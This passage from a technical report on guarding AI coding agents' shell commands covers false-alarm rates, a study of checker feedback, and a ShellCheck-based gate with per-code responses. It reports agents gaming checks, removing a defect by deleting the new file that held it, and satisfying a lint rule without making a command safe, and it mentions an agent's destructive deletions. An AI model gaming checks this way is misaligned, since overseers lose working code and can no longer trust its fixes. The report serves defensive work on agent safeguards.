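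Even at the lower rate, more than nine in ten blocks are mistakes. CARE's F1 would fall from 85% to 14%, even though the gate hasn't changed. The gate would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.15% for half of its blocks to be justified.

Liu and colleagues give a similar example with 10,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous. Static CARE would catch about 76 of those, miss 24 and block about 180 harmless commands.

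A test with no false alarms doesn't guarantee a low enough false-alarm rate either. The 22 regular expressions raised none on 329 safe commands, but a gate with a true rate of 0.9% would also raise none in a test of that size about one time in 20. Such a gate would block nine harmless commands in every 1,000 and catch, on average, only 0.35 of the two harmful ones.

Whether 12 false alarms are too many depends on who handles them. If the agent rewrites the command each time, 12 short delays are worth it to save someone's files. If a person must answer 12 pointless questions before each important one, they may approve the important one out of habit. A gate should therefore reserve "ask" for rare and serious warnings and leave the others to the agent.

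### Do agents make good use of warnings?

The best recent evidence on checker feedback comes from code other than shell. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted*, planted 31 defects in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects. Three Claude models worked on each change five times alone and five times with reports from a commercial checker. The reports gave each defect's location and the goal of the repair, but no finished fix.

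A repair counted only if the code still compiled and kept its feature:

| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with the checker's reports |
|---|---|---|
| small | 26% | 69% |
| medium | 46% | 90% |
| large | 45% | 93% |

Wynter also included five changes without defects. The models usually edited these anyway when working alone, but left the code unchanged when they had the checker, which reported nothing.

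The author's company sells the checker, and the comparison favours the checker in one respect, because the models working alone had to find the defects before fixing them, while the others received a list.

ShellCheck would probably help less than these figures suggest. Most of the gain came from rules that a model couldn't work out from the code, such as a project's requirement that every new command have a test. For defects visible in the code, the models working alone succeeded in 14 or 15 of 15 attempts. Missing quotes and unchecked `cd` commands are defects of this kind, and ShellCheck's rules are public. Nine free code analysers found only 8 of the 31 defects, so a standard linter also wouldn't have produced most of the reports.

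The study also found that feedback can backfire, because the agents sometimes removed a defect by deleting the new file that contained it. The checker normally reported such deletions to the agent. Without these reports, the number of runs in which an agent removed a feature rose from 7 to 19 for the small model, from 2 to 29 for the medium one and from 0 to 17 for the large one, out of 125 runs each.

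An agent can similarly satisfy a shell linter's rule without making the command safe, as when it changes `rm -rf *` to `rm -rf ./*`. The warning should therefore tell the agent what the danger is, for example "this may delete files in the wrong folder", as well as the change that would remove the warning.

Research that uses ShellCheck on model-written code doesn't settle whether a harness should lint every command, because no published study appears to compare an agent that receives ShellCheck's warnings with one that doesn't. While preparing training data, Yu and colleagues gave commands that failed ShellCheck or a syntax check back to a language model, allowed it up to three attempts to correct them, and discarded those it couldn't fix. *SLMFix* (2025), a paper about small models that repair code written by larger ones, uses ShellCheck to check Bash scripts but counts only syntax errors.

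### A gate with three ShellCheck codes

A harness that already has ShellCheck could still use it as a narrow gate. This example covers deletions of system directories (SC2114), deletions that an empty variable would make catastrophic (SC2115), and unchecked `cd` commands (SC2164). The hook would pass each command to ShellCheck like this:

```
shellcheck --norc -s bash -f json1 \
  -i SC2114,SC2115,SC2164,SC1072,SC1073 -
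```

According to ShellCheck's manual, the final hyphen makes the program read from standard input, and `--norc` makes it ignore settings files, so a project's preferences for its own scripts don't affect the gate. The option `-f json1` gives the hook each warning's code and position.

The `-i` list includes SC1072 and SC1073 because ShellCheck emits them when it can't parse a command. Without them, a command it can't parse would produce an empty report, just as a safe one would.

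Each code needs its own threshold and response:

| Code | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| SC2114 | any warning | ask a person, or deny if nobody is available |
| SC2115, with a variable other than `HOME` | any warning | deny, and tell the agent to print the variable and write out the full path |
| SC2115, in all other cases | any warning | ask a person, or deny if nobody is available |
| SC2164 | only if the command also deletes, moves or overwrites files | deny, and recommend `&&` after the `cd` |
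| SC1072 or SC1073 | only if the text contains a command that deletes files | deny, and ask for a simpler version |

SC2114 warns that a command deletes a system directory. The harness should send this warning to a person, because the deletion is either intentional or a disastrous mistake, and the agent can't fix it by changing the command's syntax. Agents should rarely need to delete system directories, so these reviews shouldn't be frequent.

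In a script, the best fix for SC2115 is the `:?` guard, because the variable's value may change from run to run. An agent running a one-liner in a live session can instead print the value and write the path in full, which also lets anyone reading the log check what the command will delete. But writing out the path doesn't make `rm -rf "$HOME/"` any safer, so a person should review that command. The same applies to `rm -rf /*`, which has no variable to check.

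SC2164 flags an unchecked `cd` even before a harmless command, so rejecting every command that triggers it would be too noisy. The hook can reject only those where the rest of the command contains a word such as `rm` or `mv`. This search will sometimes match harmless text, but then the agent only has to replace a semicolon with `&&`.

These are the results for some commands from earlier in the report, assuming that the source code works as described:

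| Command | Code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf /usr` | SC2114 | a person decides |
| `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*` | SC2115 | the agent prints the variable, finds it empty and stops |
| `cd build; rm -rf *` | SC2164 | the agent rewrites the command with `&&` |
| `cd build; ls` | SC2164 | runs |
| `rm -rf ~` | none | runs |
| `git reset --hard origin/main` | none | runs |

The last two rows show how little the ShellCheck gate covers. It would have stopped at most one of Claude Code's four deletions in the SaSh benchmark, and only if the agent had put the `cd` and the `rm -rf *` in the same command. dcg's default rules would probably have stopped all four, since each used `rm -rf` outside a temporary folder. A harness that can run only one of these gates should use dcg, which was designed for agents. The ShellCheck gate could be added, mainly for its check on `cd`.

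Speed is unlikely to be a problem, though there seem to be no published timings of ShellCheck on one-liners. The manual mentions high processor and memory use only for scripts of several thousand lines. It recommends turning off the data-flow engine for these, which wouldn't affect the three codes here. Even if each check took a tenth of a second, 1,000 checks would add less than two minutes.

A team could first run the gate without letting it block anything and record what it would have done with 1,000 commands. The limit on questions to a person should be strict, because if only two commands in 1,000 are harmful, two unnecessary questions would equal the number of justified ones. Denials that the agent can resolve by itself can be more frequent. Static CARE's 16 denials in 300 tasks came with only three fewer solved tasks, so about ten denials per 1,000 commands would be a reasonable starting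 limit.
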